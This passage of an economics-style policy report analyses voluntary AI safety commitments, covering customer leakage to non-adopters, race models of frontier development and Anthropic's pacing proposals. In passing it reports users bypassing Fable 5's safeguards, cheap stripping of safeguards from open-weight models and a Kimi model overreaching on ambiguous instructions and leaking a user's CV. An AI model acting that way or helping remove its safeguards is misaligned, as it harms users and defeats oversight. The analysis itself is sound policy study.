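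Adoption is lower when compliance is counted as well as signatures. Seven of these twelve developers (58%) signed in 2023, and they averaged 71% in the scoring study. Counting the other five as zero gives an average documented adoption of 41% across all twelve. That is too low, because the non-signers also do some testing and publish some results, but it is probably closer to actual adoption than 58%.

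The adopters' share is much larger when measured by sales. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. By that estimate, each of the four commitments covers at least 88% of the market. But the estimate is a year old, draws on American companies, and leaves out consumers and most of the Chinese market, so the worldwide share must be lower.

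Computing power is harder to assign. About three quarters of the capacity in Epoch AI's 2025 catalogue of large AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, though the catalogue covered only a fraction of the world total. Much of the American capacity belongs to Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computers to OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2026 accord therefore misses a large part of American capacity if chips are counted towards the companies that own them, but covers much of that part if they are counted towards the companies that train models on them.

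If the accord achieved 45% of its full benefit, its proportionality ratio would be 0.90 by number of companies and 0.51 by Menlo's estimate of sales.

### Many signatures on weak terms, or fewer on strong ones

The shares in the table also aren't directly comparable with each other, because the texts require different things. Seoul's 75% isn't necessarily a better result than the European code's 42%.

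Twelve equally risky developers could be offered one of two agreements. Six would sign the strong one, which halves each signatory's risk, and all twelve would sign the weak one, which reduces it by a tenth.

| How risks combine | Total risk removed by the strong text | Total risk removed by the weak text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' risks add up | 25% | 10% |
| Only the riskiest developer matters | 0% | 10% |

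Accidents are close to the first row, so the strong text does better for them if more than a fifth of developers sign it. Misuse is closer to the second row, so the weak text may be better there.

The proportionality ratio doesn't capture this, since the weak agreement gets a perfect ratio of 1 in both rows while leaving nine tenths of the risk in place. The agreement removes even less than the remaining tenth if the signatories were already doing most of what the text required, as may be true of the 2026 accord. The accord has the most room to change behaviour on external audits and board committees.

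Harstad's account of Kyoto and Paris suggests that weaker terms should at least bring in more members. AI commitments fit this pattern only in part. Seoul's loose terms attracted the most developers, while Meta did not sign the stricter European code and xAI accepted only one of its three chapters. But five of the eight American developers accepted the European code in full, probably in part because the law behind it applied to them anyway. Microsoft and Amazon were among those five, so strict terms can hardly have kept them out of the much looser accord in Washington.

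## Whether customers move to developers without commitments

Carbon can leak when a steel buyer switches to a mill in a country without emissions limits. AI customers can switch suppliers too, often with little more than a new account and some software changes. Each of the four sets of commitments has capable developers outside it, so a customer who dislikes an adopter's safeguards can usually find another supplier.

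### From a safeguard to a lost sale

For a commitment to drive customers away, it first has to make the adopter's product less attractive to some of them, which it can do by using up computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that starts with 45% of its computing power serving customers, 50% in research on stronger models and 5% in safety research. If the developer doubled the safety share by taking computing power from customers, their share would fall to 40%, a ninth less than before.

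A commitment can also delay a release, make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, or keep a product off the market. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that Anthropic had tightly limited access to its Mythos 5 model because of fears about hacking. The company sold a restricted version, Fable 5, more widely.

Some dissatisfied customers then switch to a non-adopter, which can spend the added revenue on chips and research. Any of these steps may not happen. Customers may stay despite their dissatisfaction, move to another adopter, or download a free model whose developer earns nothing from them.

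Even if commitments cause customers to switch developers, the developer they leave loses revenue wherever they go, but the public is worse off only if the new service is more dangerous than the old one.

### A model of customers' choices

Economists often describe choices like this with the logit model. Each customer picks the developer that appeals to them most. Part of a developer's appeal, V, is the same for every customer, and the rest is personal taste, which varies at random. Under the standard assumption about how tastes vary, a developer's share of the market is:

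**share = e^V ÷ (the sum of e^V over all developers)**

Suppose five developers all have V = 0, so each gets a fifth of the market. Three of them adopt a commitment that lowers their appeal by 0.2. This is a fairly mild handicap: a customer choosing between one adopter and one non-adopter would pick the adopter 45% of the time instead of 50%. Since e^−0.2 is about 0.82, the adopters' combined share falls from 60% to:

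**(3 × 0.82) ÷ (3 × 0.82 + 2) = 55%**

To turn market share into risk, suppose the developers make 100 sales, each carrying one unit of risk, and the commitment halves the risk of any sale it covers. Total risk is 100 units with no adopters and 50 with full adoption. With three adopters, 55 sales carry half a unit each and 45 carry a full unit, for a total of 72.5. Partial adoption therefore removes 27.5 of the 50 units that full adoption would remove, or 55% of the full benefit. Dividing that 55% by the adopters' 60% share of developers gives a proportionality ratio of 0.92.

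The leakage rate in this example is about 15%, because the adopters' risk falls by roughly 32 units and the non-adopters' risk rises by 5. The ratio is higher than 1 minus the leakage rate because the adopters' reduction includes the risk that left with their customers.

Leakage also depends on how many developers adopt. A single adopter would lose 15% of its sales, and the ratio would be 0.85. With three adopters, each would lose 8%. With four, each would lose only 4% and the ratio would rise to 0.96, because most of the alternatives would have adopted too. The first developer to adopt therefore loses the largest share of its sales, much as small climate coalitions lose a larger fraction of their emissions cuts to leakage than large ones do.

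The result gets worse if customers switch more readily or if non-adopters are riskier, and the table shows the effect of both. In the last two columns, a sale by a non-adopter starts out two or three times as risky as a sale by an adopter. The commitment would also halve the non-adopters' risk if they accepted it.

| Fall in adopters' appeal | Adopters' market share | Ratio, rivals equally risky | Ratio, rivals twice as risky | Ratio, rivals three times as risky |
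|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 36% | 0.59 | −0.16 | −0.58 |

The top row has no switching, so its ratios fall from left to right only because the developers that joined were the safest. Switching causes the rest of the decline, and in the bottom row it makes the commitment harmful if the rivals are riskier. With the original handicap of 0.2, a sale by a rival would have to be about 6.6 times as risky as one by an adopter before the commitment raised total risk.

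In the model, customers can only move between the five developers, whereas real customers may also stop using AI for a task. The model also assumes that departing customers spread evenly over the other developers, although people usually prefer a product similar to the one they had.

Market prices suggest that American and Chinese models aren't close substitutes for everyone. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. Taboga doesn't treat these figures as causal estimates, because other news moved prices in the same few days and trading in the futures may be thin. But they are consistent with non-adopters competing mostly with one another.

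### Customers with more than one supplier

The best regular data on what businesses buy comes from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards and tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 American companies. Its economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of these companies paid an AI supplier in October 2026, with 44.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the companies, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both.

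*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps also commonly use several models at once. It studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets an app send requests to models from many developers. New models varied widely in whether they took users from rivals or brought in new ones.

Switching is harder where a company has built a model into its own systems. Taboga writes that the company may have to redo things such as connections to other software, access permissions and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system.

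A company with two suppliers can choose between them task by task without leaving either. Suppose it sends an adopter 1,000 requests, the adopter's model refuses five, and an employee pastes those five into a rival's model, which answers them. The adopter loses 0.5% of its sales to this customer, too little for a market survey to detect. But if those five requests were the dangerous ones, the safeguard hasn't prevented any harm.

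A serious weakness of the logit example is that it treats every sale as equally risky. Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, where safety depends mostly on the least careful developer. Developers with commitments could therefore lose few customers on average, even if nearly all of the few customers most likely to misuse a model move to developers without commitments.

### Switching to cheaper models

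The largest recent movement of customers has little to do with safety terms. Taboga estimates how many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) OpenRouter customers sent to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | Four developers' tokens (trillions) | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 23% |

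All four developers had signed the Seoul commitments. In the logit model, the fall in their share from 62% to 23% corresponds to a drop in relative appeal of about 1.7, more than eight times the assumed effect of the safety commitment. OpenRouter data exaggerate how quickly customers in general move, because the service is designed to make switching easy. The remaining traffic also includes Z.ai, another Seoul signatory, and free models from the four developers themselves, so not all of the lost share went to non-adopters. The four companies' traffic nearly tripled in those six months, but total traffic grew much faster.

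Price explains much of the shift. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025, when closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. The open models had about 90% of the closed models' performance. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of renting chips, while a closed developer also has to recover the cost of training. Safety work probably accounts for little of the eightfold gap. When the savings are large enough, even a customer with high switching costs will move. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

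American companies gave Congress similar reasons. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating why companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons. The list includes no complaints about refusals or audits, though customisation can include removing a model's safeguards. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) raises the concern that American buyers must choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

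IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from two of the companies:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls.
- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

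Both companies said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Alibaba, which signed none of the Western commitments, therefore gained a large user but no revenue from it, so the third step in the chain failed. That may change, since the House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Free models also make spending surveys such as Ramp's less reliable, because companies that download them pay the developer nothing.

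The chairmen worry about hidden flaws and dependence on China, which are reasonable concerns for a company's own security. But using a model to summarise customer complaints adds almost no risk of catastrophic misuse, whoever made the model, and hackers could have downloaded Qwen whether or not Airbnb did.

Misuse of an open-weight model takes only one determined user. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, attackers breached several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, and public reports say they used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee also says that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. This danger comes from releasing the weights, so it would exist even if every legitimate business bought its AI from a developer that had adopted the commitments.

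Commercial customers matter indirectly, by making it worthwhile for non-adopters to keep releasing such models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

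### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Anthropic believed the government had acted after learning that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*). Customers got the models back on 1 July.

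The episode looks like a natural experiment in how customers respond when an adopter's best product disappears. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark. If customers were quick to leave, the number of companies paying Anthropic should have fallen.

It rose. 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*, gives Ramp's figures for July, from which those for June follow:

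| Supplier | Companies paying in June | Companies paying in July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| xAI | 3.1% | 4.0% |

In May, before the withdrawal, Anthropic's figure was about 41%. These figures don't rule out a temporary shift. The order covered only two of Anthropic's models and lasted nineteen days, so a company could have sent its hardest work to OpenAI during that time and still counted as paying Anthropic. The number of paying companies is also a poor measure of revenue. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

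Anthropic's position looks weaker in spending on individual models. In July, the first month after Fable 5 returned, companies spent less on it than on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports of the same Ramp data differ on the gap, with spending on Fable 5 at half of spending on Sol in 方's figures and about three quarters in IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026). Some customers may have settled on Sol while Fable 5 was unavailable. But Sol was also much cheaper, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

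None of this measures the effect of a voluntary commitment, because the government ordered the models off the market and Anthropic objected. The order may have given customers a reason to prefer models they can download, which no government or developer can switch off overnight.

### Customers who objected to a safeguard

A clearer test of a safety term began the same month, when Anthropic started keeping every conversation with Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including those of businesses used to suppliers storing nothing. Such records can help a developer catch an attacker who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

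In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quotes an adviser to companies adopting AI, who said many had an "almost allergic reaction" to an AI company holding their data. They feared the AI company might leak the data, learn from it, or use it to build competing products. Forlini reports that companies were becoming more interested in running open models on equipment they control, although this takes more expertise and can mean giving up the best performance.

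OpenAI saw an opportunity, and on 19 August it repeated its promise not to keep business customers' data and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). A day later, news came that Anthropic would relax its rule. Its business customers have been able to keep the records on their own servers since November (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026).

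Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, reports that Kharazian blamed Fable 5's disappointing sales on its price and the storage requirement together. Nobody has separated the two effects, so the number of customers Anthropic lost because of the requirement is unknown. Kharazian also described the requirement as set by regulators, whereas Forlini and Axios present it as Anthropic's own policy. The share of companies paying Anthropic still rose slightly, from 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October. The requirement seems to have put customers off one expensive model more than it drove them away from the company.

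Customers who did switch to OpenAI moved to another adopter, so the extra risk was probably small, though not necessarily zero. In August, OpenAI was still testing the new system with early customers, and its existing safeguards for customers who store nothing judged each interaction separately, so an attack spread over many requests would have been harder to spot there than at Anthropic. The two companies' approaches have since become more alike, because OpenAI requires customers who use the new system to set up storage under their own control.

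The Defense Department, a much larger customer, had a different objection. In February 2026, it pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic's loss of government business is the most direct case of an adopter losing a sale over a safety term, but the term explains only part of the loss. A private customer that disliked the limits could have withdrawn only its own business. The president's order also covered agencies that had not objected to the limits, so government action caused that part of the loss. How much risk the switch to OpenAI added depends on the terms OpenAI accepted. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar protections,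 and if those bind the department equally well, Anthropic lost the business without any leakage of risk.

### Rivals without spare capacity

A rival can only take customers it has enough chips to serve. Suppose the two non-adopters in the logit example can serve only 42 of the 100 customers. Their models would attract 45, so three stay with the adopters. The adopters then keep 58% of the market instead of 55%, and the ratio rises from 0.92 to 0.97.

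Moonshot ran into this limit in July 2026. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, it paused new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand, according to Taboga. Kimi K3 was also slow, producing about 33 tokens a second compared with 73 for Fable 5.

Scarce capacity can protect adopters in another way. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement, in the filing for its stock market listing, that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. A developer with more demand than it can meet loses little when a few customers leave, because others will take their place.

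These limits protect adopters from only some rivals. Other companies with chips can run Kimi K3 once they have the weights, as Airbnb does with Qwen. xAI, the fastest-growing rival in Ramp's data, has what Kharazian calls an "immense compute advantage". The share of companies paying xAI, by then part of SpaceXAI, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. xAI has made only some of the commitments, so whether a customer who moves there has left the adopters depends on which commitment is meant.

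### Buyers who prefer a safer supplier

Some customers will choose an adopter because of its commitments. If a reputation for safety adds 0.1 to the adopters' appeal, their net handicap in the logit example falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the ratio rises to 0.96. If it adds 0.3, the adopters gain customers, so their share becomes 62%, the ratio rises to 1.04, and leakage becomes negative.

There is evidence of this kind of demand, but most of it concerns the buyer's own safety. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented handling of their data, audits, and a supplier they can hold liable. Downloaded weights come with none of these, and users cite such concerns among their reasons for not moving to open models. A developer can also compete by preventing failures that affect its users. Moonshot has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can be too eager to act on ambiguous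 instructions, and in 2026 an earlier Kimi model disclosed one user's CV to a stranger.

Safeguards that protect people other than the buyer are harder to sell, and they can conflict with what the buyer wants. In the dispute over stored conversations, businesses wanted assurance about their own secrets, and the most careful of them wanted no records kept at all. But the records were there mainly to protect potential victims of someone else's attack.

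The Defense Department dispute offers some evidence that customers want restraint even when it doesn't directly benefit them. In the days after Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Downloading an app costs nothing, though, and the publicity alone would have attracted some people. Businesses also kept signing up, and by May more companies in Ramp's data were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. But Anthropic's coding tools were popular for reasons unrelated to military contracts, so its growth shows only that limits on use are compatible with commercial success, not that they caused it.

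## How rivals change speed when one developer slows down

A developer that slows down for safety may lose its technical lead even if it keeps every customer. Its rivals can then stay at the same speed, go faster or slow down too, and total risk depends on which they choose.

In an early model of this race, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, the advantage of finishing first tempts developers to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh note that developers in that model decide only once, so they cannot respond to a rival. Newer models include how fast developers go and how that speed changes when one of them holds back.

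### A race between three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer picks a fixed share of its computing power for research on stronger models. At full speed, that share is 50% and the period lasts 18 months.

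In the model, a developer that halves the share it devotes to research, from 50% to 25%, reaches the end point after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because research has diminishing returns and computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

Each developer's work might cause a catastrophe that wipes out all three companies. Gan adds up this danger over time as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). At full speed the probability is 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delay adds to the hazard because the developers spend longer with dangerous models, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn. An extra year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. With Gan's numbers, this reduction is larger than the hazard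 that delay adds.

Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Three developers that arrive together each have a one-in-three chance, while one that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance. If there is no catastrophe, the prize is worth three times what each developer keeps without it.

Now suppose one developer considers arriving a month later than the other two. The wait itself costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff. Falling behind lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs another 2.5%. The total cost is 2.75%, and in return the hazard from its own research falls. But this developer produces only a third of the industry's hazard. It will accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would reduce cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. In general, the hurdle is:

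**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

Here V is the fall in cumulative hazard if every developer takes a month longer, N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%). The effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning is κ (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (50%).

If a common rule delays all three developers equally, nobody's odds of winning change and the group counts the whole fall in hazard. It accepts a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25%, a hurdle 33 times lower. The results are very different:

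| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which arriving early wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no maximum delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row nearly halts research at the start and lasts more than four years beyond the original 18 months. A government might struggle to keep it in place that long. A rule that delays the end by only a year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

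### What one developer's restraint achieves

If one developer cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

Gan correctly concludes that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. It achieves 27% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. But only a third of the developers have slowed down, so the proportionality ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.8, which is only a little short of proportional.

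The ratio would be lower if the rivals did not respond. With both still at 50%, Gan's formulas give a probability of 61%. That drop is a fifth of the full reduction, so the ratio is 0.6. The ratio falls short of 1 because the initial risk is so high, as in the earlier example of five developers with large risks. The rivals' own slowdown makes up about half of the shortfall. Measured by cumulative hazard, the leakage rate is about −25%, because the hazard from the rivals falls a quarter as much as the hazard from the developer that slowed.

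Milder restraint gives similar ratios:

| Research share of the developer that slows | Rivals' share | Probability if one slows | Probability if all three do | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 0.90 |

Restraint by one developer reduces risk nearly in proportion, but it leaves that developer worse off, because its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. The next table uses Gan's formulas to calculate each developer's expected value, where 1 is the value of what a developer keeps if it doesn't win and there is no catastrophe.

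| | The developer that slows | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One slows to 0.06% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| All three slow to 0.06% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A developer that slows alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, although its chance of escaping catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%. Each rival's payoff doubles. All three would do better under a common rule than when one slows alone, but a voluntary rule wouldn't last, because any one of them could gain by speeding up again. The climate models have the same free-riding problem, but here a developer that takes part also loses its lead.

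### When rivals speed up

When one developer slows down in Gan's model, its rivals don't always slow down too. Each rival now has a better chance of winning. If that chance rises from a third towards a half, speeding up becomes more rewarding, because a lead changes a developer's chances most when its odds are close to even. But the rival also expects a larger payoff, which it would lose in a catastrophe, so it has more reason to be careful.

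Caution wins if the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps anyway. For a small slowdown by one developer, Gan finds that rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times that amount, and speed up if it is worth less. The same formulas give a lower threshold when one developer almost stops:

| Number of developers | Threshold for a small slowdown | Threshold if one developer almost stops |
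|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 |

Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth exactly 3, so rivals don't change speed when one developer slows down slightly, but they slow down too when it nearly stops. With five developers and the same prize, the rivals would speed up in both cases, and leakage would be positive.

How much second place is worth determines which side of the threshold the AI industry is on. Many American businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests a developer can do well without being the sole winner. If so, the prize would be fairly small, and rivals would respond to restraint by going faster. But a small prize also weakens the race. If Gan's prize is a quarter of the total at stake instead of half, and nothing else changes, racing developers spend only 8% of their computing power on research.

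Making research safer can also lead developers to speed up. If each month of safety work produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the lower danger would make speed more attractive, so they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%. The probability would then fall only to 66%, so the speedup would cancel about a quarter of the reduction. Gan concludes that the September accord's audits could therefore lower risk without slowing anyone down.

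Publishing research would do more to slow the race. If every developer released its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Gan assumes, rather than predicts, that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research, and chooses κ, which sets how much a lead counts, to produce that figure. The results are sensitive to κ. If a lead counts for half as much, developers spend 8% on research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If it counts for twice as much, they spend all the computing power that isn't reserved for safety work on research, and the probability is 81%.

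The 75% starting probability is also far above most estimates, as the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10%. With a starting probability of 25%, a racing developer's hurdle is about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule, instead of 33 times. One developer's restraint would also come closer to having a proportional effect, with a ratio of about 0.92 even if rivals didn't respond. If the starting probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers race at 50%.

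The model has the same problem if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because each month spent with dangerous models then carries more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals race at 50% would do better either to slow almost to zero or to go as fast as possible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so takeoff may well be that short. The model also omits revenue from customers during the race and doesn't let developers respond over time, since each chooses one research share and keeps it.

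### Developers that can react to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at top speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay below the level that current safety methods can handle. Once either firm rises above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the leading firm is above it.

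Only the leader's position affects the danger, so a pause by the follower doesn't change the risk. If the leader pauses, the risk stops growing and then falls as safety catches up, even though the follower keeps racing. If the leader is four months ahead, its pause has the same effect on risk during those four months as a pause by both firms. One firm is half of this industry, so for that time the proportionality ratio is 2 if the leader pauses and 0 if the follower does. In Gan's model, by contrast, each developer contributes a third of the hazard, whatever its position.

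In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the firm behind always races. The firm ahead advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety advance together at the rate safety improves. So if a rival keeps racing after the leader pauses, this doesn't show that pacing has failed. That depends on what the rival does once it catches up with the leader.

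Whether firms follow this strategy depends on the danger:

- **Low danger:** racing is the only one of the two strategies that holds up. Each firm gains from speed and loses little in expected disasters.
- **Intermediate danger:** either strategy can hold. Each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces itself if it expects the other to do so.
- **High danger:** pacing holds and racing doesn't, because a firm would rather slow down alone than race alongside its rival.

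Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both slow down to keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the two firms together do better by slowing down when that risk exceeds 5% a year. Each firm must also resist pulling ahead alone, which would take profit from its rival.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't rule out a race. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, there are intermediate levels of danger at which both firms race because each expects the other to. At those levels, a public commitment could help by changing these expectations, if rivals believe it.

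Secrecy makes a promise to keep to a slower pace harder to believe. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. With a six-month delay, a firm that breaks the agreed pace can develop at full speed for six months before anyone reacts. A longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead, which makes breaking the pace more tempting. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could shorten this hidden period if they told rivals or a regulator what they saw.

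Laboratory games offer only weak evidence on how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which two players repeatedly choose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The player ahead at the end wins a prize but may lose everything, and this risk rises with the player's share of unsafe steps. The experimenters' planned comparison of maximum risks of 60% and 90% found no clear difference. A later, exploratory analysis linked players' unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, which fits the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do. But a setback in this game hurts only the winner, so the experiment doesn't test how players respond to a shared catastrophe.

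Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the game. The models' behaviour varied widely, and some could recite the rules but miscalculated their payoffs, so the results are a poor guide to what companies would do.

### Rivals that copy the leader

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can advance just as fast whether or not the leader has paused. But real followers often learn from the leader, for instance through distillation, which means training an AI model on a stronger one's answers.

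*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods and models to steal. If so, leakage to China would be negative. The effect is smaller if only one American developer slows, since Chinese companies could copy another. It also shrinks as Chinese companies make more discoveries of their own.

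### Amodei's case for pacing

In two essays, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the whole industry. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that safety work needs time to keep up with AI's capabilities, which had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. He also warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

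Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei left the pace for governments and industry to settle together.

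A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and a general power to pace development. The last power would let the government block a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

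Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to develop the next one. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor without human understanding.

Amodei opposes stopping altogether, arguing that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagrees and supports pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for an international deal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires such a deal.

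These proposals mostly concern common rules, but Amodei's second essay also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the main reasons were to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. The delay was not a response to any incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects on alignment and related problems.

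Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the model sets its first milestone, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate how much AI already speeds up those engineers and how quickly that gain doubles. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has a gain of 0.5, and doubling that gain to 1 would make the engineer twice as fast as without AI. They extend the trend until the gain reaches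 the level they expect at the milestone. The model then converts the result into "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods. The forecasters can test the effect of a slowdown by comparing the dates of later milestones with and without it.

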